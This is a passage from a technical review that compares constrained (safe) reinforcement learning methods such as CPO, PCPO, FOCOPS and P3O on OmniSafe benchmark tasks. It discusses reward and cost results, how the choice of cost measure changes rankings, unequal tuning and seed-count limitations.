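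*CSPO* (2026) proposes a learned-multiplier method with an extra correction that acts only above the limit. Its experiments used OmniSafe's code on nine tasks, with a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. On the humanoid and the point robot's goal task, the older methods scored as follows:

| Task | | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed limit | Reward | 6,213 | 4,706 | 5,296 |
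| | Cost | 18.3 | 14.7 | 26.7 |
| Point, goal | Reward | 22.6 | 19.8 | 15.6 |
| | Cost | 26.9 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

On the hopper, CPO earned a reward of 1,639, but its cost of 28.1 exceeded the limit. P3O earned 1,255 at a cost of 24.4, and PCPO earned 1,113 at a cost of 22.5. FOCOPS did best on the half-cheetah, with a reward of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. The method proposed in *CSPO* earned only 2,008 there.

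These scores differ from those in OmniSafe's documentation, even with the same library, limit and number of steps. FOCOPS earned 5,296 on the humanoid here but 6,489 in the documentation. On the car goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 27.7 here and 13.3 in the documentation, while CPO's hardly differed. One reason may be that *CSPO* averages the last 100 of about 500 training epochs, whereas OmniSafe evaluates the policies after training. Averaging over many epochs makes a score depend less on where an oscillating method is when training stops.

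### How the choice of measure changes the result

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and two methods each produce ten successive policies. The first method's policies all have a cost of 26. Eight of the second method's policies have a cost of 10, and the other two have a cost of 75. The second method breaks the limit twice, compared with ten times for the first, and its average cost is lower, at 23 against 26. But its total violation is 100, ten times the first method's. Which method is safer depends on whether the harm comes from the number of violations or their size.

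Final cost leaves out violations earlier in training, which matter most if a robot learns in the real world. It is also a poor measure of how often a method breaks the limit. In *CSPO*'s counts, FOCOPS broke the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks. On the point robot's goal task, FOCOPS averaged 215 violations, PPO-Lagrangian 112 and *CSPO*'s own method 66.

An average below the limit can also hide bad runs. In OmniSafe's results, FOCOPS had an average cost of 13.9 on the humanoid, well within the limit, but the standard deviation was 39.3. That would fit one run in nine having a cost of about 125 and the other eight having none. Both *CSPO* and the C-TRPO paper report interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the results before averaging. This is sensible for reward, where one lucky seed can distort a comparison, but for cost it discards the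 worst quarter of the results, which matter most when testing safety.

Another problem is that a strict cost limit, though reasonable for a safety benchmark, can let a small difference in cost decide the winner. *CSPO* highlights the best reward among methods with an average cost of at most 25. On the car goal task, its own method wins with a reward of 27.1 at a cost of 24.0. PPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more, 27.7, but its cost was 26.8, so it didn't qualify.

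Tuning was unequal in most of these comparisons. *CSPO* set the strength of its own correction to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, but it gave P3O the same penalty factor on every task. SafePO added clipping to FOCOPS and allowed up to 40 passes over each batch, four times as many as the FOCOPS paper. Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings specific to each method, such as the multiplier's learning rate, but kept the trust-region size the same for all of them, which left little to adjust in CPO.

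With only five seeds, many differences are too small to interpret. On the easier point goal task, OmniSafe reports 20.5 ± 1.4 for CPO and 15.0 ± 9.0 for FOCOPS. If the ± values are standard deviations across five seeds, the difference of 5.5 is only about 1.3 times its standard error. A difference in the same direction across many tasks is more convincing, though tasks that share a robot aren't fully independent.

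### Which rankings recur

The most consistent result is that PCPO earns less reward than CPO, the opposite of what the PCPO paper reported overall. PCPO earned less on 13 of OmniSafe's 14 tasks and, in Ji and colleagues' results, on all six speed-limit tasks and 19 of the 20 easier navigation tasks. The error in OmniSafe's PCPO code may have lowered PCPO's scores, and *CSPO*'s too. But PCPO also earned less in GUARD, which has its own implementation, so that error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

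It is much less clear that PCPO is safer than CPO. Its cost was lower on only six of OmniSafe's 14 tasks. On Ji and colleagues' 40 navigation tasks, its cost was lower on 20, higher on 16 and equal on four.

Whether FOCOPS or CPO earns more reward depends on the task. In both OmniSafe and SafePO, FOCOPS earned more on the ant, half-cheetah, humanoid and walker, while CPO earned more on the hopper and swimmer. CPO also usually earned more on navigation, including 16 of the 20 easier tasks in SafePO. *CSPO* likewise reports a higher reward for CPO on the car and point goal tasks, along with a lower cost. However, it also reports CPO well ahead on the humanoid, so the pattern is less reliable for locomotion than for navigation. The FOCOPS paper, by contrast, reported that FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on every task it tested.

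P3O's ranking varies the most between studies. It had the highest reward on both main tasks in its own paper, but its rewards were low in both OmniSafe's benchmark and the C-TRPO comparison by Milosevic and colleagues. Its safety results also differed, with final costs mostly above the limit in OmniSafe's table and well below it in the C-TRPO comparison.

None of the four methods consistently outperforms PPO-Lagrangian, the standard baseline. In OmniSafe's table, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on eight of 14 tasks, compared with seven for PCPO, six each for CPO and FOCOPS, and four for P3O. It also earned more reward than any of the four on the ant and humanoid tasks, while staying within the limit on both. On the easier car and point goal tasks, though, it earned only about half to two thirds as much as CPO.
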